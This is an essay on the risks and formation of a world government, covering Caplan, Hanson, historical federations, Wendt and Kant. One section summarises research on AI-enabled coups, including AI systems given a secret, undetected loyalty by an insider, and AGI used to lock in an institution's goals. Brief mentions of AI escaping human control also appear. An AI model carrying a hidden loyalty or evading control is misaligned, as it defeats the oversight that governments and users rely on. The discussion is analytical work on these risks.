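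Caplan's explanation is that new leaders came from the senior officials, who were also the people most likely to see the outside world. They saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A totalitarian state can prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then can't borrow new ideas, so it falls behind and may become weak enough for foreigners to overthrow.

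A totalitarian world government would have no rival states, so it would not have to choose between openness and isolation. Its officials would have no better society to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against dangerous change.

The argument rests on very few cases, as Caplan admits. He counts the fall of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. North Korea only partly fits his theory. Isolation seems to have kept its rulers in power, but they have lasted more than seventy years beside one of the richest countries in Asia, so the pressure he expects from a free neighbour can take a very long time to bring down such a state. Still, his main point holds up well. It is hard to think of a totalitarian government that fell without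 either losing a foreign war or having a leader who had lost interest in terror, and a world government would have no foreign state to lose a war to.

The argument also doesn't show that a divided world is safe. Caplan thinks the three totalitarian empires in George Orwell's novel *1984*, which are always at war, could be nearly as stable as a single one, since their officials would see nothing better abroad. The protection comes from having at least one free society somewhere, which is more likely when there are many countries.

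### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. The estimate changes with the circumstances:

| If this happens | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents are free to use it as they wish | 3% |
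| The same screening becomes cheap, under extensive government regulation | 10% |

He calls these estimates guesses. They are based only on his reading of the history, without data or a model, and they do not fit together well. If a single world government has a 25 percent chance of leading to lasting tyranny, an overall estimate of 5 percent implies at most about a 20 percent chance that one ever forms. Yet he also writes that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". If he means a chance above one half, his overall estimate should be above 12 percent.

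The 25 percent figure is the relevant one for choosing between world orders. It is surprisingly low for an argument against world government, since it means that even Caplan gives a single government a 75 percent chance of avoiding lasting tyranny.

Caplan reports in a footnote that Bostrom, in correspondence, raised the possibility that a democratic world government would protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Bostrom also suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might conquer the rest of the world. Caplan replied that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough. He expected any world government to begin democratically, perhaps by the route Europe took from a common market to a political union, but saw a danger that it might turn totalitarian later.

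His reply about breakthroughs is the weakest part of the chapter. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years, and a four-year lead in a fast-moving technology could give a much larger advantage than it did then. If Bostrom is right about this, the world might still end up with a world government even if people refuse to build a democratic one.

Caplan counts fear as a risk factor for totalitarianism. Totalitarian movements have always claimed that the world faces a grave evil that only great sacrifices can remove, so a campaign to save humanity from extinction could help such a movement to power. He accepts that a small chance of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without drastic action, but he thinks claims of such doom have usually been wrong. On Econlib (2008), he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and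 that he had never lost a night's sleep over totalitarianism, his own subject.

### Decay with nothing to replace it

A world government could also fail by slowly decaying. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks why some systems improve with age while others decay. Large software systems nearly always decay. Each new feature ties together parts that used to be separate, which makes the next change harder, until the owners give up and write a new system from scratch. Hanson sees something similar in legal codes, firms and empires.

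He finds much less decay where there are many competitors. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, but an industry with many firms keeps innovating because new firms take business from old ones. When a few firms dominate an industry, innovation drops sharply. A world government would have no competitors, so its officials would be freer to enrich themselves, suppress dissent and make their own positions permanent. If it worked badly, there would be no better government elsewhere.

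This is an argument from analogy, and Hanson presents it as a question. Some of his evidence is mixed, since a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age. He later added a study that found premodern states became more fragile as they aged. But most of those states had rivals, so their history can't show whether an old state without rivals would collapse or carry on.

Separate states can decay together too. Hanson points out that governments already copy each other's policies on medicine, finance, aviation and nuclear power, because officials around the world belong to one community and don't like to stand out. Policies within a coalition of states could become alike in the same way. He tentatively suggests keeping global institutions simple and modular, with few connections between them. That favours a separate authority for each technology, since the members could replace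 one without rebuilding the rest.

Decay might at least bring down a bad world government. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that the first attempt will promise more than it can deliver. It would also inspire less loyalty than nations do, because people often unite against outside threats and it would face none. Many people would vow never to try again. Hanson advises anyone who wants a world government to learn in the meantime how to run large organizations well.

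He has since described a danger in that advice. *Beware Competent World Govt* considers futarchy, his proposal for a government in which people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies to achieve them. If futarchy worked, it could make a world government competent enough to last. A futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents content might be very good at stopping rivals while a contented humanity drifted towards extinction.

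In the same post, Hanson mentions a worry that a world government might commit civilizational suicide. Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that war between states is the main cause of mass killing, and that elections at fixed intervals stop a passing mood from becoming policy. One reader calculated that a world government with the same yearly suicide rate as people, about 13 in 100,000, would have a 99 percent chance of surviving a century but only a 26 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. Nothing suggests that governments share the human rate, but even a tiny yearly risk becomes serious for an institution that is supposed to last forever.

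### Rule without people

Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last much longer, because the Soviet government after Stalin kept the country in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. Such a government was in more danger from secret sceptics who rose through the party. Caplan therefore worried more about brain scans to detect doubters, psychiatric drugs or genetic selection to make people docile, and life-extension technology that would let a dictator rule without ever needing a successor. AI could remove the danger from sceptics more directly, by doing the jobs that people in the party, the police and the army do now.

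Every ruler so far has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Gorbachev, and they failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Soldiers and police officers have families, consciences and a fear of being on the losing side. An automated army would have none of these unless its designers built in something similar.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that would go undetected when the government used them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup. Any state with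 advanced AI faces these dangers, but a coup in a world government would leave no other government to shelter opponents or resist its army.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) ask in *AGI and Lock-in* whether anyone could keep power forever, which is harder than seizing it. They go through the ways institutions have changed or ended in the past, and conclude that once AGI exists, it will be technically feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any set of goals for millions of years, though they do not claim that anyone will want to.

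Founders die, and their successors interpret their wishes differently. An institution run by AI could instead store a complete mind that holds the original values and consult it about new situations. Error-correcting codes can keep digital information intact for extremely long periods, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.

Unlike human staff, AI systems might not have aims of their own, if their designers could test them in thousands of simulated situations and inspect their reasoning. Experience might still shift their goals, as it does with people, so the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state. It could also put important decisions to a vote among many copies with slightly different histories, which would cancel out random changes. If some line of thought kept changing the systems' values, a cautious institution could forbid it, even if that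 meant ending progress in philosophy.

Finally, regimes can face outside intervention. An institution with unchallenged economic and military power could make loyal AI systems that far outnumber people. It would need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a competing power, or leaving for space. This would remove Caplan's remaining limit along with the others, and the institution's goals would persist even if its rulers died.

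All this depends on solving the alignment problem, which nobody has yet done. Solving it means getting AI systems to reliably do what their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people keep building more capable systems without solving it, the likely alternative is rule by AI systems with goals that nobody chose, so failure would not be reassuring. They are less sure about changes that arise inside the institution, and put the odds of practically eliminating them at better than even.

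Their argument is more about power than government. They describe an institution set up by a large majority of the world's economic and military powers. A strong enough coalition could set one up without becoming a world government. The same methods could also protect something good, such as democratic elections or a ban on certain weapons. A world government would make lock-in easier mainly because it would already have the power the institution needs.

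### Which safeguards would survive capture

Advocates of a world government can reply that they want a limited one. Its constitution could divide power between several branches, limit its authority to a few dangerous technologies, let members leave, and dissolve the government after, say, thirty years unless members renewed it. These sensible rules would do a lot to stop honest officials from gradually taking on too much. It would be harder for them to restrain a faction that had already taken control of the top offices and the forces they command.

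An expiry date on emergency powers does little to restrain a captured central government, which can announce that the emergency continues. A right to leave helps a member only if it can defend itself afterwards. Under Einstein's plan, members would have had neither the right to secede nor any military strength of their own. A world government's provinces would also lose their internal diversity if the central government saw their example as a threat.

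Separated powers survive better when the separation is physical. A court with no forces of its own relies on soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and automated soldiers would follow whoever controlled their software. The separation is much harder to get around if a weapon works only when several independent authorities each turn a key, as in Deudney's design. Limits on an authority's powers also hold up better if it never acquires the means to exceed them. For example, a faction that took over an agency with inspectors but no army would gain no military force.

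A safeguard survives the capture of a world government when it leaves weapons, computing power or essential keys outside that government's control. But a member strong enough to resist a tyrant is also strong enough to resist an honest authority that wants to shut down the member's weapons laboratory. People who want a world government because treaties are too weak will be reluctant to accept this.

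AI might offer a partial solution. Finnveden and colleagues think machines could preserve goals such as making sure that future decisions are made democratically. An automated army could have similar limits built in, so that it refused to fire on protesters or stopped obeying the government on the expiry date. Everyone would need to check that the limits were real and that nobody could remove them. This is the alignment problem again, made harder because the people doing the checking would not trust each other.

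### A break-even calculation

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some future technology will almost certainly devastate a world as loosely governed as this one, is a reason for stronger global governance. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (November 2018), Hanson replied that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance should look equally hard for new drawbacks. He also said that he had never seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage. The researcher Anders Sandberg had looked and found no strong trend.

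That is a fair point against people who say the danger is already rising, but it does little to weaken the hypothesis, which is about weapons that nobody has invented. Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. He fears that extreme, unlikely scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, because some of these scenarios call for more governance and others for less.

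A simple calculation can show how likely tyranny would have to be to outweigh the benefits of a world government, although it can't settle which scenarios are likely. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a world of separate states has a 0.2 percent chance of extinction each year. The chance over a century is then 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent, close to the one in six that Jebari and Adler took from Ord. Suppose also that a world government would cut the yearly risk to 0.05 percent, or about 5 percent over a century.

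The chance of getting through the century is then 82 percent without a world government and 95 percent with one. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, and a world government adds a chance *t* of it, the chance of a good outcome under a world government is 0.95 × (1 − *t*). This falls to 82 percent when *t* is about 14 percent, so a world government is the better bet only if *t* is below that figure.

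Creating the government is also risky. A great power might fight to stay out, or attack because it expects its rivals to control the new government. If the transition has a probability *r* of ending in extinction, the chance of a good outcome falls to (1 − *r*) × 0.95 × (1 − *t*). The table shows how much extra chance of tyranny would cancel the gain.

| Risk of extinction in the transition | Tyranny half as bad as extinction | Tyranny as bad as extinction | Tyranny twice as bad as extinction |
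|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 14% | 7% |
| 5% | 19% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% | 4% | 2% |

A transition risk of 14 percent would cancel the whole gain even if tyranny were impossible. The last column reflects Caplan's suggestion that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

His 25 percent is well above 14 percent, but it covers a thousand years, so the two can't be compared directly. With the same invented yearly risks, the chance of extinction over a thousand years is 86 percent with separate states and 39 percent with a world government. The extra chance of tyranny would have to reach 78 percent to cancel that gain, so someone could accept Caplan's estimate and still want a world government. If both yearly risks were ten times smaller, the break-even point over a thousand years would be 14 percent again, and Caplan's estimate would count decisively against a world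 government. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous a divided world is, and Caplan, who was worried only by nuclear war, thinks it is not very dangerous.

The example also may make the world government look too good, because it assumes that a tyranny would prevent disasters as well as a democracy would. Caplan argues that totalitarian governments are bad at foreseeing disasters because their officials fear reporting bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But once such a government takes a problem seriously, it can put enormous resources into solving it, as Stalin did to get the atomic bomb.

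The calculation also leaves out the value of waiting. Separate states can still unite later, but a world government might be impossible to undo. However, Bostrom's argument about lead time implies that people who wait for clear evidence of danger may wait too long. The risk of the transition comes at the beginning, before the new government has prevented anything, and depends heavily on whether states join willingly or under threat.

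## How separate states have united, by consent and by force

States have merged into larger ones many times, some willingly and some under threat, and those cases are the best evidence about how a world government might form.

### Federations and their enemies

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that a federation is a bargain politicians make for military reasons. The leaders who offer the bargain want a bigger country, either to meet a threat or to prepare an attack. The leaders who accept it give up some independence for protection or a share of the gains. In a later handbook chapter, which adambrown.info quotes, Riker stated as a law that every successful federation must have faced a serious threat, or a chance for aggression, that its members could deal with "only with a bigger government".

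One problem with explaining federations by outside threats is that a determined theorist can find a threat almost anywhere. Riker explained Nigeria's federation of 1954 by the ambitions of Kwame Nkrumah's Ghana, which was then still a British colony. According to the notes on adambrown.info, a proper test would also look for cases where states faced a threat and did not federate. There are many such cases, because states in danger usually form an alliance instead, which lets them keep their own armies and leave when the danger has passed.

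Parent's *Uniting States* offers a narrower theory. It argues that states unite voluntarily to pool their strength only against an unusual kind of threat, one that is "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared" (quoted in Schwartz, *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*). These conditions make sense because a weak threat is no reason to give up sovereignty, and an overwhelming one may make surrender look wiser. If the threat will soon pass, an alliance is enough. If it endangers one state much more than another, the safer state won't agree to unite.

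Schwartz objects that Parent left out the United Arab Republic, the 1958 union of Egypt and Syria, which Schwartz attributes to domestic politics. Syrian officers and politicians were losing control of their country and feared a communist takeover, so they asked the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, for a union. Syria left in 1961 after a coup. A government may therefore seek a union to save itself from opponents at home, but this one lasted only three years, so it is poor evidence that such a motive can hold a union together.

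A union of all states would have no outside enemy and nobody left to attack, so neither of Riker's motives would apply to it.

### America and Switzerland

The thirteen American states formed a league before they formed a federation. Under the Articles of Confederation of 1781, Congress could ask the states for money and soldiers but could not tax anyone, and changing the Articles required all thirteen states to agree. Britain still held forts on American soil and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American trade, but Congress could not pay for the troops to do much about either. The constitution of 1787 gave the new government its own taxes, army and courts, so it could act on citizens directly.

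Its drafters also dropped the unanimity rule. Nine states were enough to start the new government, so a reluctant state could no longer block it and had to decide whether to stay outside alone. Even this standard example of union by consent involved some coercion. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when the Senate voted to cut off its trade, and then joined by 34 votes to 32.

Switzerland united partly by force. In 1845 seven Catholic cantons formed a separate league, the Sonderbund, and in November 1847 the other cantons went to war to dissolve it. The fighting lasted less than a month and killed about a hundred people. The winners wrote the federal constitution of 1848, and most of the defeated cantons voted against it but had to join anyway. Austria had sympathized with the Sonderbund and might have intervened if it had not faced revolutions at home. The Swiss did have a foreign threat,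 as Riker's theory requires, but their union also depended on a civil war and the lucky timing of Austria's revolutions.

### Europe stops at the army

In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Jebari and Adler quote his hope that this would make war between the two countries "not only unthinkable but materially impossible", since both needed coal and steel to make weapons. Six countries signed the treaty in 1951.

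They then tried to do the same with their armies. After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the United States wanted West Germany to rearm. France feared a new German army and proposed a European one instead. The six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. By the summer of 1954, however, Stalin was dead, the Korean War was over and American troops were protecting Western Europe through NATO. On 30 August the French parliament rejected the treaty by 319 votes to 264.

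This fits Parent's theory well. The threat had eased, and an alliance dealt with what remained with less sacrifice. But many French deputies also feared Germany, which would have been a fellow member, and an outside threat does not remove that kind of fear. The European Union, which grew out of the coal and steel treaty, makes binding law for 27 countries, but they keep their own armies and any of them can leave, as Britain did in 2020.

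The coal and steel treaty is still encouraging for anyone who wants a narrow authority over one technology. Five years after the Second World War, France and West Germany agreed to share control of an industry that both needed for fighting. They agreed partly because West Germany was still under allied supervision and wanted to be treated as an equal, so it gained sovereignty from the deal. A country that leads in a new technology would instead give up some sovereignty by sharing control of it.

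### Union by conquest

Qin, the westernmost of China's Warring States, conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BC. The six had faced this dangerous common enemy for generations but never federated. They made alliances, which Qin broke up with bribes and separate deals. Qi, the state farthest from Qin, mostly stayed out of the final wars and fell last. Parent's theory can explain why the six did not unite, because the threat to Qin's neighbours was much greater than the threat to Qi.

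Conquest can produce a lasting state even if the conqueror's own dynasty soon falls. China's first emperor imposed a single script and a single set of weights and measures, but revolts brought down his dynasty within fifteen years. The Han dynasty reunited the empire after another war and ruled it for most of the next four centuries.

Germany united partly by force and partly by consent. Most German states had belonged to a customs union with Prussia for decades, yet in 1866 many of them fought against Prussia on Austria's side. Prussia won, annexed several of them and led the rest of the north into a federation. Decades of trade had not been enough to bring in the southern states, but they joined when they shared an enemy with Prussia, during the war of 1870–71 against France. About 180,000 soldiers died in that war.

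To conquer the whole world, a state would have to defeat others that have nuclear weapons, which is probably impossible unless some new weapon gives it a decisive strategic advantage. The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks the oceans alone would stop a conqueror, because armies have such trouble crossing them. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones and cyberattacks have made distance less of a barrier. They are probably right, but the attacker would still lose its own cities to nuclear retaliation.

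### Can a technology take the enemy's place?

Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks a war with weapons of mass destruction could speed up the creation of a singleton. Fear of a technology might have the same effect before a disaster happens.

A dangerous technology could meet two of Parent's conditions. Fear of engineered pathogens or uncontrollable AI might become intense, and it would have no obvious end, since nobody can uninvent them. The requirement that all states share the threat equally is harder to meet. The country that leads in AI expects the largest benefits and may feel as safe as Qi did.

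A dangerous technology also differs from a hostile army because a state may gain by facing it alone. A state that faces an army alone is in more danger, but if most countries joined a union and stopped developing advanced AI, a country that stayed out would be safer because of their restraint and could also pull ahead of them. The members would fear each other too, because any of them might be developing the technology in secret.

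Nuclear weapons are the closest thing we have to a test of whether a dangerous technology leads states to unite. According to Jebari and Adler, the American writer James Burnham argued in 1947 that these weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire that controlled all of them. Almost eighty years later, neither has happened. States responded to the danger mainly by forming opposing alliances, though the two sides also signed some treaties with each other.

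An AI system that had escaped human control and was attacking everyone would be more like an ordinary enemy, because it would threaten every country and no country would gain by staying out of a union. But by then there might not be enough time to draft a constitution.

### What unity does to violence

States can still fight each other after they unite, in what is then a civil war. The cases below are well-known examples rather than a representative sample, but they show how large such wars can be.

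| Union | How it formed | Later war inside it | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | By consent, under some pressure | Civil War, 1861–65 | 620,000 to 750,000 |
| Switzerland | By majority vote, after a short war | None since 1848 | None |
| China | By repeated conquest | Taiping Rebellion, 1850–64 | 20 million or more |
| Nigeria | By negotiation under British rule | Biafran War, 1967–70 | 500,000 to 3 million |
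| Yugoslavia | By agreement after the First World War | Wars of the 1990s | About 140,000 |

Some unions have ended without a war. Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, and Czechoslovakia split in 1993. In both cases the larger partner let the smaller one go. A world government that forbade secession, as Einstein wanted, would be committed to fighting any member that tried to leave. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected resistance to a world government to produce endless civil wars, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

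Most armed conflicts today are within states. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) used data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and found 65 active conflicts that involved at least one government, the most since 1946. Only eight were international. The program counted about 244,600 deaths from organized violence in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026).

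Counting conflicts makes wars between states look less important than they are, because one of the eight, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, was among the three main causes of conflict deaths that year. Rustad puts battle deaths at about 153,000 for civil and international wars together. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports another 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence (attacks on civilians) and 14,500 from fighting between groups such as drug cartels. Much of the one-sided violence was in Sudan, and a government above the states would have prevented it only if it had been willing and able to send troops there.

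These figures weaken the case for a world government as a source of peace more than the case for it as protection against extinction, because even the Taiping Rebellion could not have killed everyone. That protection depends mostly on who holds the nuclear and biological weapons if the union breaks up. Southern states seized federal arsenals in 1861. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in four of the new countries. Three of them gave theirs up peacefully, but the breakup of a world government might not end as well.

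### Wendt's inevitable world state

*Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) argues that every route eventually leads to a world state. Wendt guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. National armies could still exist under its command, and it would not need a single leader. Wendt thinks a completed European Union would qualify if it covered the whole world.

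Part of Wendt's argument is about weapons. States that don't trust each other compete to develop better ones, so war becomes more destructive, and states can no longer protect their people behind their borders. Wendt admits that this is not enough to make a world state inevitable. Nuclear states can deter each other and may prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty. Even if all would be safer under a common government, none can trust the others to obey it until it exists.

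He therefore adds a second force, which he takes from the philosopher Hegel. People and nations want recognition, meaning that others accept them as having rights, and they will sometimes die for it. Those who lack recognition keep struggling, so any order that denies it is unstable. Wendt describes five stages:

1. States treat each other as enemies without rights. Strong states conquer weak ones, while equals exhaust each other until they agree to mutual recognition.
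2. States respect each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. As these become more costly, citizens grow less willing to die in them.
3. States settle their disputes peacefully but have no duty to help each other, so a single aggressor can threaten the system.
4. States all defend any member that comes under attack. However, a member can still leave and rearm, so everyone's safety depends on goodwill.
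5. A world state makes recognition enforceable.

Great powers are the main obstacle, because they gain least from the last step. Wendt expects them to change their minds as destructive weapons spread to small states and terrorist groups, and as smaller states join together to balance them. But great powers could also try to stop others from getting the weapons, as they have done with nuclear weapons for decades. And people probably need enforceable recognition less than Wendt thinks. Norwegians don't seem to feel threatened by Sweden, even though no higher authority compels Sweden to respect them.

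The theory is hard to test because Wendt sets no deadline and allows for any number of setbacks. He argues that even if the Axis had conquered the world, its empire would have either broken up or granted its subjects recognition and become a true world state. He would certainly be proved wrong if the weapons driving the process destroyed civilization first.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt, a constructivist, has abandoned constructivism's central idea that people's ideas and choices shape world politics. On that view, a world state is possible but not guaranteed.

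### More states, not fewer

The period since 1945 fits poorly with Bostrom's argument from the long growth of political units. There were seventy-odd sovereign states in 1945, and the United Nations now has 193 members. Very few independent states have merged since then. Germany in 1990 and Vietnam in 1976 were divided nations that reunited, Vietnam after a war. Tanzania, which Tanganyika and Zanzibar formed in 1964, is one of the few other mergers that lasted.

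Counting states is a crude test of how united the world is, because a world of many states can have strong common institutions. But the share of the world's people ruled by the largest government has also fallen, from about a quarter under the British Empire between the world wars to less than a fifth today.

Wendt thinks the states that former colonies formed support his theory. In 1945 most people lived in empires that did not recognize them as full subjects, and he argues that nations must win recognition before they can join something larger by choice. The desire for recognition is a reasonable explanation of why the empires fell. There is much less evidence that nations choose to join something larger once they have it, since most former colonies have guarded their independence closely.

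According to the publisher's summary of Parent's book, the number of states has kept rising even though trade and communication are stronger than ever. Jebari and Adler cite trade's growth from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022 as one sign that a world system of governance, if one comes at all, will arrive within centuries rather than millennia. Both can be right, because Jebari and Adler's definition includes a loose union of sovereign states. The growth in trade is some evidence that such a union will form, but very little evidence that a world state will.

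New technology could change the trend. Bostrom suggests that better surveillance and AI would make a singleton easier to create, while encryption might make a centralized one harder to create. The last eighty years are a reason to doubt that a world government will emerge by itself soon, but they don't rule out a sudden change in what one state can do.

### Government before community

Like Harold Bradley, the theologian Niebuhr thought that supporters of world government were trying to build it in the wrong order. In his 1949 essay "The Illusion of World Government", partly reprinted in Foreign Affairs' *What Was the Liberal Order?* (2017), he argued that people cannot create a government simply by deciding to have one, although a tyrant can sometimes impose one. He also argued that a government has only a limited ability to turn its subjects into a community. Police can deal with a few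 lawbreakers if nearly everyone else obeys the law willingly, but they cannot create that willingness.

Niebuhr had made a similar argument in 1946 against the idea that nations could sign a social contract as individuals supposedly once did. Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* quotes his reply that all human communities had "a long history of organic cohesion" before they deliberately changed their institutions. Niebuhr also noticed that much of the enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian, which was a poor start for a community that would have to include Russia.

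The American and Swiss cases support Niebuhr. The Americans had just fought a war together and mostly shared a language, and the Swiss cantons had been allies for centuries. But Niebuhr underestimated how much governments can unify a people given enough time. In 1863 about a quarter of the French population lived in communes where people spoke no French. Schools, railways and military service had made most of them into Frenchmen by 1914. India has held together as a democracy of more than a billion people with dozens of major languages, which suggests that a political community can be very large and diverse.

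Both examples also depended on force. French kings had acquired much of their territory by war, and the British had conquered most of India before Indians took over its government. In 1948 India sent its army into Hyderabad, whose ruler had refused to join. A world government without a community behind it could use the same methods, but it would need to survive for generations before they worked. If the danger that justified creating it was only ten or twenty years away, it would have to control the world's most powerful countries while many of their citizens still saw it as foreign rule.

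## Why peaceful states might keep the peace among themselves

A coalition of peaceful states could begin much sooner than a world government because its members could remain separate peoples and keep their armies. It would depend on those states choosing not to fight one another, since no higher authority could stop them. The philosopher Immanuel Kant explained in 1795 why they might make that choice, and political scientists have since studied whether they do.

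### Kant's treaty

Kant's *Perpetual Peace* is written as a draft treaty, whose preliminary articles would make war less likely. One would gradually abolish standing armies, because each state's army leads its neighbours to enlarge their own, until peace costs more than a short war and a state attacks to escape the expense. Kant thought that saving money for a war would have a similar effect, since rivals who knew the amount would strike early. Such a strike would be a preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Another article forbids states to interfere by force in each other's constitutions.

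Kant thought permanent peace also required every state to become a republic, by which he meant a state with representative institutions and a legislature separate from the executive. Its citizens would have to consent to a war, and they would be cautious because they would do the fighting, pay the costs, repair the damage and carry the debt. A king who owns his state gives up nothing in a war, not even his hunting and banquets, so he can start one for trivial reasons. Kant rejected what he called democracy, in which the whole people both make the laws and carry them out, as a kind of despotism. A modern democracy with an independent parliament and courts is close to his republic, but a country that merely holds elections may not be.

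The republics would form a league to protect each member's freedom. The league would try to end all wars, not just one as a peace treaty does. It would have no power to make laws for its members or compel them to obey. Kant expected it to grow from a single powerful republic that others would join over time.

States would also owe foreigners a narrow form of hospitality. A state could turn a peaceful visitor away if doing so would not cause his death, but it could not treat him as an enemy. Kant hoped that visits and trade would eventually bring distant peoples under common laws. He also condemned the Europeans who had treated America and parts of Africa and Asia as lands without owners, and he thought China and Japan were wise to keep such visitors out. As Caranti explains in *The Kantian Federation*, Kant thought the whole world would have to adopt all three reforms to abolish war forever.

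In a supplement to the essay, Kant argued that the spirit of commerce sooner or later takes hold in every country and cannot coexist with war, so governments that need money will try to prevent wars whatever their morals. He thought this was reliable enough to make peace worth working for, but not reliable enough to predict it.

### Why Kant stopped short of a world state

Kant's reasons for preferring a league seem to conflict. In one passage he writes that the only reasonable way for states to leave lawlessness is to accept public laws, as individuals have done, and form a growing state that eventually includes every nation. But states do not want this, so he settles for the "negative surrogate" of an alliance that holds war back and is always in danger of failing.

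Elsewhere Kant argues against having a single state at all. He says laws get weaker as a government's territory grows, so a power that absorbed all the others would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. This argument combines Caplan's fear of a tyranny without rivals and Hanson's fear of decay, though Kant, unlike Caplan, expected the tyranny to end.

Scholars still dispute whether Kant saw the league as second best. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, argues that he did. On her reading, the league is a first step towards a world federation that can enforce its laws, but states must join it willingly. People who live without any law gain a legal order even from a bad state, whereas states already have one. If states could force each other to unite, the strongest would write the terms and might destroy rights that the citizens of a weaker and more just state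 enjoyed. Good intentions would not justify force either, since people who want to be rid of their dictator may still not want to join the federation that removes him.

Mikalsen (2010), in *In Defense of Kant's League of States*, replies that the league was Kant's final goal and that a world state would itself be unjust. He also criticizes the legal scholars Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka, who think Kant let states coerce one another into a world state. Scholars also disagree about the federation in Kant's earlier essay on universal history, from 1784. Kleingeld thinks it had coercive powers, while Katz (2018), in *Kant's 'Bund'*, thinks it was voluntary, like the later league.

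Kleingeld is more convincing about the ideal, because Kant says directly that states reject in practice what is correct in theory. Kant's warning about despotism concerns one state absorbing the others, which is different from republics agreeing to a federation. Still, Kleingeld and Mikalsen agree that nobody may force states into a union, which rules out the peaceful hegemony by conquest that Russell hoped for in 1945.

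### Why democracies might not fight each other

Political scientists call the modern version of Kant's claim the democratic peace. It holds that democracies rarely fight one another, though they may often fight non-democracies.

Kant's explanation, that voters avoid war because they suffer from it, is incomplete. It implies that democracies would be peaceful towards everyone, but Britain, France and the United States have fought many wars against dictatorships and colonized peoples. An explanation of peace between democracies therefore has to involve something about both sides.

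One possible reason is open politics. A government that must defend its policies to an opposition and a free press finds it harder to bluff or to break a promise quietly. This may ease what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once it has grown stronger. Two democracies can also watch each other's debates and would probably notice preparations for an attack. But elections bring in new leaders who may drop their predecessors' promises. A democracy's promises are therefore more credible when its courts and legislature back them.

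Openness may fail when a transformative technology is involved. The American government hid the atomic bomb project from most of Congress during the Second World War, and Vice-President Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. If a democracy can keep a programme this secret within its own government, its allies cannot rely on learning about it from its newspapers.

Trade gives both sides something to lose in a war, but Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914. Shared institutions, such as the European Union, give states a place to settle disputes and learn about each other's plans. Most established democracies both trade with each other and share institutions, so it is difficult to tell which of the two keeps the peace.

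### How strong the evidence is

Researchers usually list every pair of states in every year, record whether both were democracies, and check whether they fought. A common definition of war requires at least 1,000 battle deaths, and fewer than a hundred wars between states since 1816 meet it. Democracies were rare for much of that time, so a lack of wars between them could be partly luck. If both states were democracies in a tenth of all pairs, and wars broke out between pairs at random, the chance that none of 20 wars would be between democracies is about 12 percent. For 50 wars, it is only about 0.5 percent. To get more data, researchers also count smaller disputes in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

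The record has a few borderline exceptions. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistan's army planned the operation, and accounts still differ on how much the prime minister knew. Pakistan therefore fits Kant's idea of a republic poorly, but the case also shows why not every elected government should be counted as peaceful.

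Hidden causes are a bigger worry than luck. States do not become democracies at random, so something else that democracies have in common might explain why they don't fight. Defenders of cigarettes once suggested, similarly, that some gene might make people both smoke and get lung cancer. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied that if smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, a gene that fully explained the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name such a gene.

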